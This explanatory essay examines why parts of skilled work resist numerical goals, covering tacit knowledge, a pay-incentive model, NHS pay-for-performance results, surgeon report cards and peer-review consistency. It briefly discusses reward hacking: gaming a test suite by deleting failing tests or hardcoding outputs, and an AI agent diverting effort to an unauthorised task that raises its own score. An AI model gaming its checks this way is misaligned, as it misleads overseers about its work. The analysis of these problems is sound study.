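# Which parts of skilled work resist being written down as a numerical goal

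## What it means to write a job's goal as a number

Skilled work mixes things that anyone can count with things that only other skilled people can judge. A software company can count the automatic tests that new code passes, and a law firm can count the cases it wins. Neither count shows whether programmers will still be able to work on that code in three years, or whether the firm gave sound advice to a client who was always going to lose. People ask experienced programmers and lawyers to judge those questions, but these experts often disagree, and even when they agree they sometimes cannot explain why. Philosophers took up the problem in the middle of the twentieth century because it bears on how scientists know things. Economists met it when they studied pay, and AI developers met it in training, since one of the main ways to improve an AI system is to score what it produces.

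A *task* is a piece of work with an observable result, such as diagnosing one patient or drafting one contract. Economists who study automation often divide jobs into tasks. The US Department of Labor's occupational database lists more than 19,000 task statements across more than 900 occupations. In *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, Schaal (2025) had AI models rate those tasks on criteria including how much each relies on knowledge that is hard to put into words. A *competency* is an ability that a person carries from one task to the next, such as diagnostic skill or an eye for a weak argument. Nobody can observe a competency directly, so employers and examiners infer it from how tasks turn out.

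A *success criterion* is a statement of what counts as doing a task well, precise enough to sort good results from bad. "Write good code" is not precise enough, because two people could both accept it and still sort the same ten programs differently. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that someone uses in place of the thing they actually want, as when a university counts citations because it wants valuable research. Even a very good proxy can change when the thing it stands for does not.

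### One pull request

A pull request is a proposed change to a shared body of code. Other programmers review it and decide whether to merge it into the program. Suppose an online shop sometimes charges a customer twice, and a programmer opens a pull request to fix that.

Part of what makes the fix good is *verifiable*, meaning that a fixed procedure, such as a program, can check it without anyone's judgement. The old tests still pass, and a new test that reproduces the double charge failed before the change and passes after it. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) searched for features that predict which pull requests get merged. Among the checks a program could run, the most predictive were whether passing tests still passed, whether failing tests now passed, and whether the patch applied and the test suite ran.

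Other qualities are *articulable*, meaning that people can put them into words that another judge can apply, even if no program can check them. For example, the message that comes with the change should say what changed and why. A program can confirm that the message exists and count its words, but it takes a reader to tell whether it explains the bug. That criterion was among the strongest of those put into words for pull requests, along with whether the change did a single thing that a reviewer could take in. The reader here was a language model, and Spangher and colleagues point out that articulability depends on the judge. "Follows our conventions" means little to a judge who doesn't know the conventions.

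The *tacit* part of skilled work is what people show in their actions and choices but can't put into words. For example, a senior engineer may feel that a design doesn't suit the project even though the fix works and the message is clear. If asked why, the engineer may come up with a reason. That reason is then articulable and could go into a *rubric*, a written list of criteria by which a person or a model grades work. The tacit part is whatever still affects the engineer's verdicts beyond the reasons they can give.

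Spangher and colleagues turn this into something one can estimate. They write the judgement of a text X as a sum:

P(X) = V(X) + A(X) + T(X) + ε(X)

V is what programs can check, A is what worded criteria add to that, T is what judges share beyond both, and ε is noise and personal preference. To estimate T, the researchers train two models to predict the recorded human decisions. One sees only the scores from programs and rubrics, and the other also sees the texts themselves. The "articulability gap" is how much better the second model predicts. They call it a gap because they have ruled out several other explanations for it, such as too few criteria or weak judges, but have not shown that it is tacit knowledge as a person holds it. No expert wrote a rubric for the study, and a good expert rubric might close some of the gap.

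Companies that rely on code review already treat passing tests as only part of what makes a change acceptable. Google's published account of its review process describes three approvals, which one person often gives together. Another engineer confirms that the code does what its author claims and that a colleague can understand it, an owner of that part of the codebase agrees that the change belongs there, and someone with a company credential in the programming language approves its style. Automated tools now do many of the correctness checks, and Google says it values review less for correctness than for ensuring that changes are understandable and will still make sense as the codebase grows. This is one company's unmeasured opinion of its own process, but it suggests that checking the verifiable part of a pull request may be the smaller part of a reviewer's job.

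AI developers need a number for a more mechanical reason, because reinforcement learning can't adjust a model without one. The model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and the training procedure makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The reward can come from an automatic check (reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, or RLVR), from a judge, usually another model, that applies a rubric, or from a model fitted to people's recorded choices. These sources correspond roughly to the verifiable, the articulable and the tacit. Their prices differ greatly, since a test suite can grade any number of attempts for just the cost of running it, while people are slow and have to be paid. Spangher and colleagues note that the cost of collecting human preferences rises steeply as tasks get longer and more complicated. So developers have a reason to train on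 whatever part of a job a program can check, whether or not that part matters most.

### Knowing more than one can tell

The word "tacit" comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher. *The Tacit Dimension* starts from his observation that "we can know more than we can tell." People can recognise a familiar face among a million but cannot say how. His best example is riding a bicycle. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966), he explains that a cyclist corrects a lean by steering into a curve on the side of the lean, with a radius proportional to v²/α, where v is the speed and α is the angle of the lean. Nobody learns to ride by studying this rule, and people who ride well have never heard of it.

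Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, takes several examples from professional training. Medical students struggle for weeks before they can make out true shapes in a lung X-ray. Textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but Polanyi calls that knowledge useless until the student has learned to apply it at the bedside. He also describes how the British police of the time built a likeness of a suspect from a file of 550 facial features, letting the witness pick the closest eyes, lips and chin. Even with that many features, the composite was only one clue among others.

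Polanyi's explanation is that a skilled person attends *from* the clues *to* the whole they make up. Focusing on the clues themselves breaks the whole apart, as when a pianist concentrates on the fingers and seizes up. A teacher therefore cannot simply tell a pupil what to know. The teacher points to examples and the pupil works out what they have in common, but then the pupil cannot put the knowledge into words either. Polanyi thought that scientists likewise follow no rules when they find a question worth pursuing. He eventually concluded that all knowledge is tacit or rooted in something tacit, because applying any written rule takes a skill that the rule does not contain. That may well be true, but it applies equally to every task, so it does not help distinguish one task from another.

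A skill can also be scored even when experts cannot say how they do it. The cyclist cannot explain how to balance, but any bystander can see whether the cyclist fell off. Reading a lung X-ray is similar, up to a point, because the doctor may not be able to say how they recognised a tumour, but a biopsy can confirm that it is there. Tacit skill is hard to score mainly when the skill is the judging itself and there is no outside fact to check the judgement against. The engineer's feeling about the design is closer to that case than the cyclist's balance is.

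In the 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to copy a new laser design from the United States. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a critical essay on his work, recounts that no scientist managed it from written sources alone. Everyone who succeeded had been in personal contact with someone who already knew how. Some of what they passed on was knowledge that nobody realised they had. For example, the inductance of one lead mattered, and builders got it right by copying a short lead without knowing why its length mattered.

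Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, later sorted such cases into three kinds. *Relational* tacit knowledge goes unsaid for no deep reason, according to Collins's *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*. Someone is keeping a secret, or the expert doesn't realise that the other person needs telling. *Somatic* tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as balancing on the bicycle. *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people pick it up by taking part. Collins holds that relational and somatic knowledge can be made explicit in principle, but that collective knowledge cannot, "as far as we can foresee". In his example, a machine can take over much of a master baker's work, but not the judgement of how far a finished loaf may vary and still be acceptable, because other people set that standard and continue to set it.

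These kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together and feel the same to the person who has them. An expert who says "I just know" may be describing something that no one could write down or something that no one has yet tried to. Chicken sexers, who tell male from female chicks at a day old, learned the trade by handling live birds while an expert checked them. In a 1987 study that Spangher and colleagues quote, Biederman and Shiffrar gave novices about one minute of instruction on a single visual cue, and their accuracy on 18 difficult photographs rose from 60.5% to 84%. A good part of the sexers' intuition was therefore what Collins calls relational, meaning that it could be written down but had not been.

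Collins remarked that a robot with fast enough reactions might ride a bicycle by Polanyi's formula, so that this aspect of cycling is "not quite so tacit after all". *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that a robot somewhere else cannot change what a human rider knows, and that Collins has slid from describing knowledge to describing tasks. This seems right about knowledge, but someone trying to write down a goal is concerned with the task, and if some person or machine can state the criterion, it hardly matters that the original expert could not.

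### Five reasons a goal resists a number

People who call a goal unmeasurable may mean quite different things, and the remedies differ too. The categories below are a working distinction, not an established taxonomy, and a single task can have several of these difficulties at once.

Experts may disagree about what is good, and in research they often do. Spangher and colleagues compared the criteria that predict how often other researchers cite a paper with the criteria that predict whether it wins a prize. The two rankings agreed only weakly, with a correlation of 0.47, where 1 would mean the same order. A laboratory that wants to score its papers for quality has to decide whose idea of quality to use, and it can't settle that by measuring better.

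Experts may also agree on a judgment without being able to say why. The medical educator ten Cate, whom Spangher and colleagues quote, wrote that supervisors choosing a trainee to look after a critically ill patient "often know who to pick, even if they can't tell exactly why." General practitioners similarly describe feeling alarmed during a consultation before they can name the cause. Such reports need some caution. In *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions*, 518 clinicians in England assessed 8,394 children with coughs and chest infections. The feeling that something was wrong was associated with things already in the record, such as wheeze, pallor and shortness of breath. After adjustment for other associated factors, it was not associated with whether the child had to come back. Experts' quick impressions can also differ. Brennan, Gandomkar and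 colleagues (2018) note in *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs* that radiologists can spot an abnormal mammogram at better than chance after a momentary glimpse. But when 39 radiologists gave half-second impressions in *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, their agreement with one another was only 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

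In other cases, experts can say why work is good or bad, but no mechanical check exists. A partner at a law firm can tell a junior that a brief must deal with the strongest precedent against the client, and another lawyer can check the brief for that. No fixed procedure settles which precedent is strongest. A language model can offer an answer, but that answer is also a judgement. People may also apply the same written criterion differently. Spangher and colleagues cite work by Daniel Ho, one of their co-authors, in which food-safety inspectors applied one written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60% of the time. Having the inspectors review one another's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not.

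Sometimes a good check exists but comes too late, costs too much, or puts someone in danger. Code owners at Google ask of a change, "Will this code be easy or difficult to maintain?" Counting the hours that colleagues spend on the code over the next five years would answer that, but the owner has to decide this week. A doctor could test a hunch about a feverish child by sending the child home and waiting, but no decent doctor would do that. The usual solution is to measure a proxy, which is an early, cheap sign of the later result.

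A measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once people or systems aim at it, which is known as Goodhart's law. The test suite is a good check when a programmer is trying to stop the shop from charging people twice, but a programmer who only wants the tests to pass can delete the failing test or write code that recognises the test's inputs and returns the expected answer. The problem is easy to miss because the check may have reliably sorted good changes from bad ones for years, while nobody had a reason to beat it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed in 2020, in a result that Spangher and colleagues cite, that optimising a proxy which leaves out part of the true objective can even make the outcome worse than not optimising at all.

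## What happens when part of a job is paid by the number

Economists had reached a similar conclusion about human workers almost thirty years earlier, while trying to explain why so many employers pay a fixed wage even when they can count part of what their workers produce. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained this by pointing out that most jobs have several parts. A bonus for one part makes people work harder, but it also shifts their effort toward that part and away from the others. An employer can lose more from this shift than it gains from the extra work.

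One of their examples is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. Supporters of such schemes expect the teacher to work harder, while opponents expect the teacher to drill tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Both can be right about the same teacher. Some teachers also cheat. In 1989 a geography teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating. But the argument holds even if everyone is honest and the test fairly measures what it covers.

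### One bonus and two tasks

In the model, a worker chooses how much effort to put into each task, and effort is a burden to the worker. The employer benefits from all the effort but sees only signals of it, each equal to the true effort plus a random error. Pay is a fixed sum plus a bonus for each unit of signal. If the error for some task is very large, the bonus for that task depends almost entirely on chance.

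A small example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. Let a be the worker's effort on a task that the employer measures exactly, and b the effort on a task that the employer cannot measure. The burden of this effort on the worker, expressed in money, is ½(a² + b²) + ½ab. The squared terms make each task more tiring the more of it the worker does, and the last term makes each task more tiring the more the worker does of the other. The worker cares about the job and gets satisfaction worth 1 from each unit of b, which is unpaid. The employer pays a bonus of p for each unit of a. The work is worth a + 3b to the employer, so a unit of effort on the unmeasured task is worth three times as much as a unit on the measured one.

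The worker then chooses a and b to make this as large as possible:

pa + b − ½(a² + b²) − ½ab

A worker who does some of both tasks will stop when the reward for one more unit of each equals the extra effort it takes, so p = a + ½b and 1 = b + ½a. Solving these gives a = (4p − 2)/3 and b = (4 − 2p)/3. With no bonus, the formula for a is negative, so the worker does none of a and one unit of b.

| Bonus per unit of measured work | Measured work (a) | Unmeasured work (b) | Worker's cost of effort | Value to employer (a + 3b) |
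|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The worker is now working harder than before and producing less of value, though an employer who looked only at the measured work would think the bonus was a great success. Once the bonus is large enough to change what the worker does, each extra unit of measured work displaces half a unit of unmeasured work, so the bonus lowers the total whenever b is worth more than twice as much as a. A bonus above 2 raises the total again, because the worker has already stopped doing any unmeasured work. But to get back to a value of 3, the employer has to offer a bonus of 3, and the worker's effort then costs 4.5, more than the work is worth.

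The result comes from the ½ab term, which makes the two efforts compete. Without it, the worker does one unit of b whatever the bonus is, and bonuses of 0, 1 and 2 give values of 3, 4 and 5. If the term has a minus sign instead, so that doing one task makes the other easier, the same bonuses give 4.67, 8 and 11.33. Holmstrom and Milgrom have a general formula for the best bonus:

(B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

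B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of one more unit of measured and unmeasured work, respectively. C₁₂ is how much harder doing one task makes it to do more of the other. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly each task gets harder as the worker does more of it. The denominator shrinks the bonus when the measure is noisy (σ²) and the worker dislikes risk (r). In the example, the numerator is 1 − 3 × ½, which is negative, so no positive bonus is worth paying. If the sign of C₁₂ is reversed, the numerator is 2.5, and the employer should pay a generous bonus.

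Anyone who ties pay to a number should first ask whether the measured and unmeasured parts of the job compete. They usually do if both have to fit into the same working day, but they may not if the measured work helps with the unmeasured work. For example, having to write tests can help a programmer understand the code better.

The example also assumes that the worker would do some of the unmeasured task without being paid for it. Without that motivation, b is zero from the start, so a bonus can't reduce it, and the values become 0, 1 and 2. The case for a fixed wage is therefore strongest for people who care about their work, presumably including most doctors and researchers.

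Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss several remedies, the first of which is not to pay for the number. Homeowners rarely offer a builder a bonus for finishing on time, although lateness is easy to measure, because a builder in a hurry might work less carefully. Commercial construction contracts often do include such bonuses, which Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute to the work being more standardised, so that the buyer can specify and monitor quality. Another remedy is to split the job, so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and earns bonuses while someone else does the rest on a salary. They concede that this fails when the measured and unmeasured parts belong to the same task, like the speed and quality of a production line worker. An employer can also forbid activities that compete with the unmeasured work, and they suggest that some of the rigid rules of bureaucracies exist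 for this reason.

They also cite Anderson and Schmittlein's study of why American electronics firms employ their own salespeople in some districts and use independent agents in others. The best predictor of an in-house sales force was how hard it was to measure each person's sales. That fits the model, but it doesn't show that unmeasured work suffers when firms pay for the measured kind. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the same theory to AI systems, where the measure is unusually transparent.

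### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities use it to control something. He was writing about monetary policy. Central banks had noticed that the money supply moved in step with things they cared about, but the relationship broke down when they tried to use it to guide policy. The popular version extends this to any measure that people aim at.

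Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, proposed his own law at about the same time. He wrote that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the process it was supposed to monitor. Goodhart's version is that the number stops being informative. Campbell added that the work itself gets worse, as it does for the employer in the example.

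The model also shows how Goodhart's law can hold without any cheating. Energetic workers tend to do more of everything, so before there is a bonus, an employer can reasonably take a high count of measured work as a sign that the worker does a lot of unmeasured work too. After the bonus, the count is still accurate, but the employer can no longer use it to judge the unmeasured work, because a high count may mean only that the worker has given up on the rest of the job.

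Neither law specifies how large the effect is. A target that raised the measured part of a job by a third and lowered the rest by one per cent would fit both laws and still be worthwhile, so whether a target is a good idea depends largely on what has happened when people have tried one.

### Paying family doctors by results

In April 2004 the National Health Service (NHS) began paying family doctors for meeting targets. The scheme, called the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF), is still one of the largest of its kind. It linked up to a quarter of doctors' income to 146 indicators, 76 of them clinical. A practice earned points according to the share of its patients who received a particular kind of care, such as a blood pressure check. By 2007 a full score was worth about £31,000 per doctor. The designers chose a wide range of indicators partly to stop doctors from concentrating on a few.

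Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*, tested whether doctors neglected what the scheme left out. They used the records of 653,500 patients at 148 English practices to follow 23 paid activities and 19 unpaid ones. For each activity, they projected the trend from the three years up to early 2003, before practices knew the targets, and compared it with what happened later. In the first year of payment, 22 of the 23 paid activities exceeded their projections. The largest gains, of more than 30%, were all in recording whether patients smoked. Progress then levelled off, and by the third year 14 of the 23 were still above their projections.

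The unpaid activities kept to their trends in the first year but had fallen behind them by the third. Unpaid measurements, such as checking the cholesterol of patients with high blood pressure, were 5.6% below projection as a group, and unpaid prescribing was also significantly below. Both were still improving, but more slowly than before. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts an effect in this direction, but this one was much smaller than in the worked example.

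Doran and colleagues acknowledge that the study has weaknesses. The NHS introduced the scheme everywhere at once, so there were no practices outside it to compare with. The unpaid prescribing activities mostly involved avoiding dangerous drugs, while the paid activities involved giving useful ones, so the two groups might have diverged anyway. The delay also counts slightly against the theory, since doctors changed their behaviour most in the first year. Practices may have coped at first by working extra hours, but nobody has shown this.

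*Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies of the scheme and reanalysed their data where possible. The figures below are median differences, in percentage points, between the quality of care that practices recorded and the quality that earlier trends predicted. "Complex processes" are tasks such as screening a diabetic patient's eyes, which a doctor can't usually fit into an ordinary appointment.

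| What happened to the payment | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced, all indicators | +6.1 | +0.7 |
| Introduced, complex processes | +24.3 | +10.1 |
| Never paid | 0.0 | −1.9 |
| Withdrawn, all indicators | −10.7 | −12.8 |
| Withdrawn, complex processes | −36.6 | −46.1 |

The row for unpaid care uses the same 19 activities that Doran and colleagues studied, so it isn't independent confirmation. A separate patient survey in the review found that continuity of care, roughly whether people see a doctor who knows them, got slightly worse after the scheme began. Doctors might plausibly give up continuity, because it is valuable to patients and takes up appointments.

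The targets improved some care. Indicators that started lower tended to improve more in the first year (the correlation was −0.77). Complex processes improved most, and among treatments, flu vaccination did. For the targeted conditions, hospital admissions that good primary care should prevent fell by 7.7% relative to unrelated admissions by the third year, although Ho and colleagues caution that other programmes were also trying to reduce them. Some practices extended the improved care, such as advice on giving up smoking, to patients they weren't paid for, so the measured and unmeasured work there seem to have reinforced each other.

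Screening and vaccination may have responded well because the count is so close to the thing people want, such as a patient having had a flu vaccination. Results were weaker for goals further from the count. Practices improved only slightly on intermediate outcomes such as controlled blood pressure, and deaths from the targeted conditions fell no faster than expected from a matched group of other countries. In the terms of the model, the NHS had also set its bonuses without reference to what the work was worth. *Incentive payments are not related to expected health gain* compared the size of the payments with published estimates of the lives that each kind of care could save, and found no relationship.

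### When the payments stopped

The NHS later dropped parts of the scheme, which provided another test. *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives* (Minchin, Roland and colleagues, 2018) followed 2,819 English practices with more than 20 million patients. It compared twelve indicators whose payments ended in 2014 with six whose payments continued. Within a year, performance had fallen on all twelve and hardly changed on the other six.

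How far the recorded rates fell depended on how the information got into the record. Notes that a doctor had given lifestyle advice to patients with high blood pressure dropped by 62.3 percentage points. Doctors have to type those notes themselves, so many may have kept giving the advice without recording it. Thyroid tests dropped by 12.1 points, and because the laboratory's results enter the record automatically, fewer patients must have had the test. Minchin and colleagues conclude that both the paperwork and the care changed. If the thyroid tests are any guide, care changed much less than the largest falls in the records suggest.

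Scotland abolished the whole scheme in 2016, while England kept it. *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (Morales, Minchin and colleagues, 2023) used England as a comparison and found that, after three years, 10 of 16 indicators were significantly lower in Scotland than predicted. The gap was 40.2 points for care plans in serious mental illness, 22.8 points for diabetic foot screening and 13.7 points for controlled blood pressure in people with hypertension. Flu vaccination showed no significant difference. Similarly, *Assessing the uptake of incentivised physical health checks* (Matias, Jacobs and Aragón, 2024) found that uptake of checks on weight, cholesterol and alcohol use in people with serious mental illness changed as soon as the NHS removed the payments, and again when it brought them back.

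The Scottish results don't prove that care got worse overall, because Morales and colleagues had data on only 16 indicators, all for things that the scheme used to pay for. The government ended the scheme to cut bureaucracy and give doctors more time for their patients. If doctors used that time well, the benefit would be in the unmeasured part of the job. In the worked example, removing a bonus of 1 cuts measured work from 0.67 to zero but raises the total value. We can't tell from these data whether the same happened in Scotland.

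The simplest version of the model assumes that doctors' own motivation stays the same throughout, so it wrongly predicts that ending a payment will undo only the gain the payment produced. For the 14 groups of indicators with data on both, Ho and colleagues report a median gain of 1.4 points three years after payment began and a median loss of 3.9 points three years after it ended. They suggest that payment may have displaced some of the doctors' own motivation, which did not return when payment ended. But quality was already rising before 2004, and if that rise would have slowed anyway, the comparison with trend understates the gain from payment.

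Some of the recorded improvement was not real. Blood pressure readings that counted towards payment were systematically lower than readings from other times of the year, and clustered at the target. A doctor can get this result without inventing a reading, for example by taking a second one when the first is slightly too high and recording the lower one.

### Surgeons, researchers and programmers

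In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing report cards on how patients fared after coronary bypass surgery. The states paid no bonuses, but reputations were at stake. A surgeon can improve a published death rate by operating better or by refusing the patients who are most likely to die. A surgeon with 90 patients who each have a 1% risk of death and 10 who each have a 20% risk would have an expected death rate of 2.9%. Turning away the ten high-risk patients would lower it to 1%. Adjusting the rate for patients' health before surgery removes this advantage only if the records contain everything the surgeon can see.

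*Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a survey in which 66% of New York heart surgeons said they would be less likely to accept a high-risk bypass patient than an equally risky patient with a torn aorta, whose operation would not appear in the reports. In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2002) used national records from Medicare, the American public insurance for the elderly, to study what happened to patients. They looked at everyone at risk of needing heart surgery, including those who never had it, so surgeons could not make the results look better by refusing the sickest patients.

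Dranove and colleagues found that surgeons had become more selective, spending had risen and health outcomes had worsened, especially for sicker patients. The report cards also did some good, because more of the sicker patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for complex cases, according to NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients*. The evidence on deaths is weaker than these findings suggest. The systematic review *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes* calls the estimated rise in average mortality statistically marginal, and Dranove and colleagues limit their conclusion to the short run.

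Holmstrom and Milgrom's model allows for workers who raise their score by doing something the employer never wanted. This is a more direct problem than neglecting unmeasured work. Turning away a dying patient helps only the score, whereas a family doctor who records smoking and skips a cholesterol test has at least done something useful.

In research, the standard example is Australia, which in the 1990s based part of each university's funding on how many publications it produced, with little regard to quality. A university earns more under such a formula if its researchers split one good paper into three thin ones. But with only one country and no control group, we can't tell how much of any later change in Australia's papers was due to the formula, so people who cite it as a proven case of Goodhart's law are claiming too much.

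The best-known case in software is only an anecdote. In 1982 managers at Apple asked engineers to report each week how many lines of code they had written. Bill Atkinson had just rewritten part of the graphics software, making it much faster and about 2,000 lines shorter, so he reported −2,000.

### When checking is the scarce part

In all these cases somebody could eventually look at the unmeasured work. A head teacher can sit in on a lesson, and a patient notices when no doctor remembers them. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) ask in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* what happens when AI produces work faster than people can look at it. They use "verify" more loosely than a programmer would, to mean that a person finds out whether a result is actually good, using judgement if necessary.

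Their model compares two costs for every task in the economy. The first is the cost of having AI do the task, which rises with the task's complexity and falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The second is the cost of having a person verify the result:

cost to verify = wage × time until the truth comes out ÷ the verifier's experience

A compiler error shows up in milliseconds, but it takes years to find out whether a venture capital investment was a good one. The wait is a burden even if the verifier does nothing, because someone is liable for any mistake until it surfaces. Experience reduces this burden because an expert can often foresee how something will turn out.

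Adding up tasks gives two shares. Number the tasks along a line from 0 to 1, and let the bracket 1[…] equal 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 when it does not:

m_A = ∫₀¹ 1[c_A(i) < w] di

m_H = ∫₀¹ 1[c_H(i) < B] di

m_A is the share of tasks for which the cost of AI (c_A) is below the human wage (w), and m_H is the share for which the cost of verification (c_H) is below the most anyone will pay for it (B). The paper calls the difference, Δm = m_A − m_H, the measurability gap.

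They expect the gap to widen from both ends. More computing power lowers the cost of automation for every task. Meanwhile, junior staff learn to judge work by doing routine work themselves, so if AI takes over the routine work, fewer people become experienced enough to verify anything. Experts also wear away their own advantage, because each correction they make is training data for the next system. In the model, some of the work that nobody verifies passes every test and fails the person who wanted it. The amount is

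(1 − τ)(1 − s_v)L_a

where L_a is the amount of AI labour, s_v is the share that people can afford to verify, and τ is alignment, which runs from 0 to 1. Alignment plays the same part here as the worker's own motivation in the two-task example. If τ is 1, nothing goes wrong even when nobody checks, just as a conscientious teacher on a fixed salary still teaches pupils to write.

The gap between the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply and the share that people can afford to check is an unreliable guide to the danger. Suppose there are ten tasks of equal size. AI can do seven cheaply, and people can afford to check five, three of which are among the seven. The gap is 0.2, but four of the tasks that AI does go unchecked. If AI can do three tasks and people can afford to check six others, the gap is −0.3, but nobody checks anything that AI does. Catalini and colleagues recognise this and say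 that the real risk lies in tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. They still use the gap to drive the decline in alignment in their model, because they expect the gap and the share of such tasks to move together when automation grows faster than verification.

The bottleneck is also partly a matter of definition. Once a check becomes mechanical, as when someone writes a unit test for it, it counts in the model as machine work, so verification includes only the checks that still need a person. This part may shrink slowly, but that depends on how fast people learn to turn judgements into tests.

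The core model fixes the wage and the verification budget, but in practice neither would stay fixed for long. A company that loses a lawsuit over unchecked work will raise its verification budget, and insurers may insist on it. Catalini and colleagues make this point and recommend liability rules that would lead companies to spend more on verification. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) lets wages adjust in a model where an AI agent divides its capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task that raises its own score. In that model, price changes partly discipline the agent.

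People can also usually choose how thoroughly to verify work. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models this choice for a worker using AI. A quick look catches the obvious errors, while deeper checks mean redoing the calculation or calling in a specialist, and require more and more effort. As a result, a slight improvement in the AI can make a worker switch abruptly from checking its output to passing it on unread.

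The pessimistic conclusion depends most on an assumption about AI systems that check other AI systems. Such checking would be cheap and would in principle close the gap, but Catalini and colleagues argue that a checker trained on similar data will miss the same errors. They represent this with a penalty that makes alignment decay much faster under AI verification than under human verification. They assume the penalty is large rather than estimating it. If two models trained in different ways make mostly different mistakes, the penalty could be small, and the share of work that people can afford to have checked would grow with computing power too.

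## How consistently doctors, lawyers, researchers and programmers can be graded

Catalini and colleagues assume that a buyer who pays an expert enough will learn whether the work is good. That is reasonable when the expert is checking code for a bug that charges customers twice. But two experts may read the same research paper equally carefully and reach opposite verdicts, leaving a buyer who paid them both still unsure whether it is good. Researchers have measured how often experts disagree in several professions, including research.

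### One paper, two committees

The cleanest test comes from NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, which accepts about a quarter of submitted papers. In 2014 its chairs sent a random tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. The 2021 chairs did the same with more papers, and without telling the committees. The table combines figures from *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023).

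| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted, or the authors withdrew | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Share of accepted papers that the other committee turned down | 49% | 51% |

Two committees that each accept a share p of the papers at random will disagree on 2p(1 − p) of them. In 2021 p was 0.227, so random committees would have disagreed on 35.1% of the papers. The real committees' disagreement rate was about a third lower. Counting a paper as agreed when a committee had marked its decision as one that could go either way lowers the 2021 disagreement rate to 16%. But on 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous.

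Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the 2014 reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones, but the decisions alone don't show this. In 2021, a second committee accepted 15% of the papers the first had rejected and rejected 51% of those the first had accepted. Random committees would have produced 23% and 77%, because they reject most papers. Both of the real figures are about a third below chance, so the gap between them doesn't show a difference in skill.

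The papers' later citation counts are better evidence. Seven years later, the scores of the 414 accepted papers had no significant correlation with their citation counts (0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence could trace, the correlation was weak but real (0.22). One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Citations are only a proxy for quality, and the accepted papers had all scored fairly well, which left less variation for the scores to predict.

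The committees agreed least about which papers were the best. If the 2021 conference had accepted only the papers that its committees picked out for talks and other special attention, one committee would have chosen 29 and the other 25, with three in common. Beygelzimer and colleagues note that those choices also depended on how broadly interesting a paper was, which may be more subjective than a score. Even co-authors, who know their papers best, disagreed about a third of the time when they ranked papers they had written together, compared with half the time if they had flipped coins.

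To find out where the disagreement came from, Cortes and Lawrence split each score into three parts:

y_ij = f_i + b_j + ε_ij

Here y_ij is the score that reviewer j gave paper i, f_i is the part that all reviewers of the paper share, b_j is how generous the reviewer is in general, and ε_ij is that reviewer's particular opinion of that paper. They fitted this to about 6,000 scores and found variances of 1.28 for f_i, 0.24 for b_j and 1.27 for ε_ij. Chairs can correct for generosity, but about half of the remaining variation is opinion that the other reviewers don't share.

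Averaging several reviews should cancel some of that. The *reliability* of a score is the share of its variation that comes from real differences between the pieces of work. If a single review has reliability r, the average of k independent reviews has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r at 0.5 and three reviewers, the average scores from the two committees should have had a correlation of about 0.75, but the actual correlation was 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence consider this consistent with their model because they compare it with 0.50, which is the model's prediction for two single reviewers rather than two averages. The committees seem to have had less in common than the model implies. This may be because reviewers on the same committee influenced one another, which the model would treat as a shared view of the paper.

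### Grant panels

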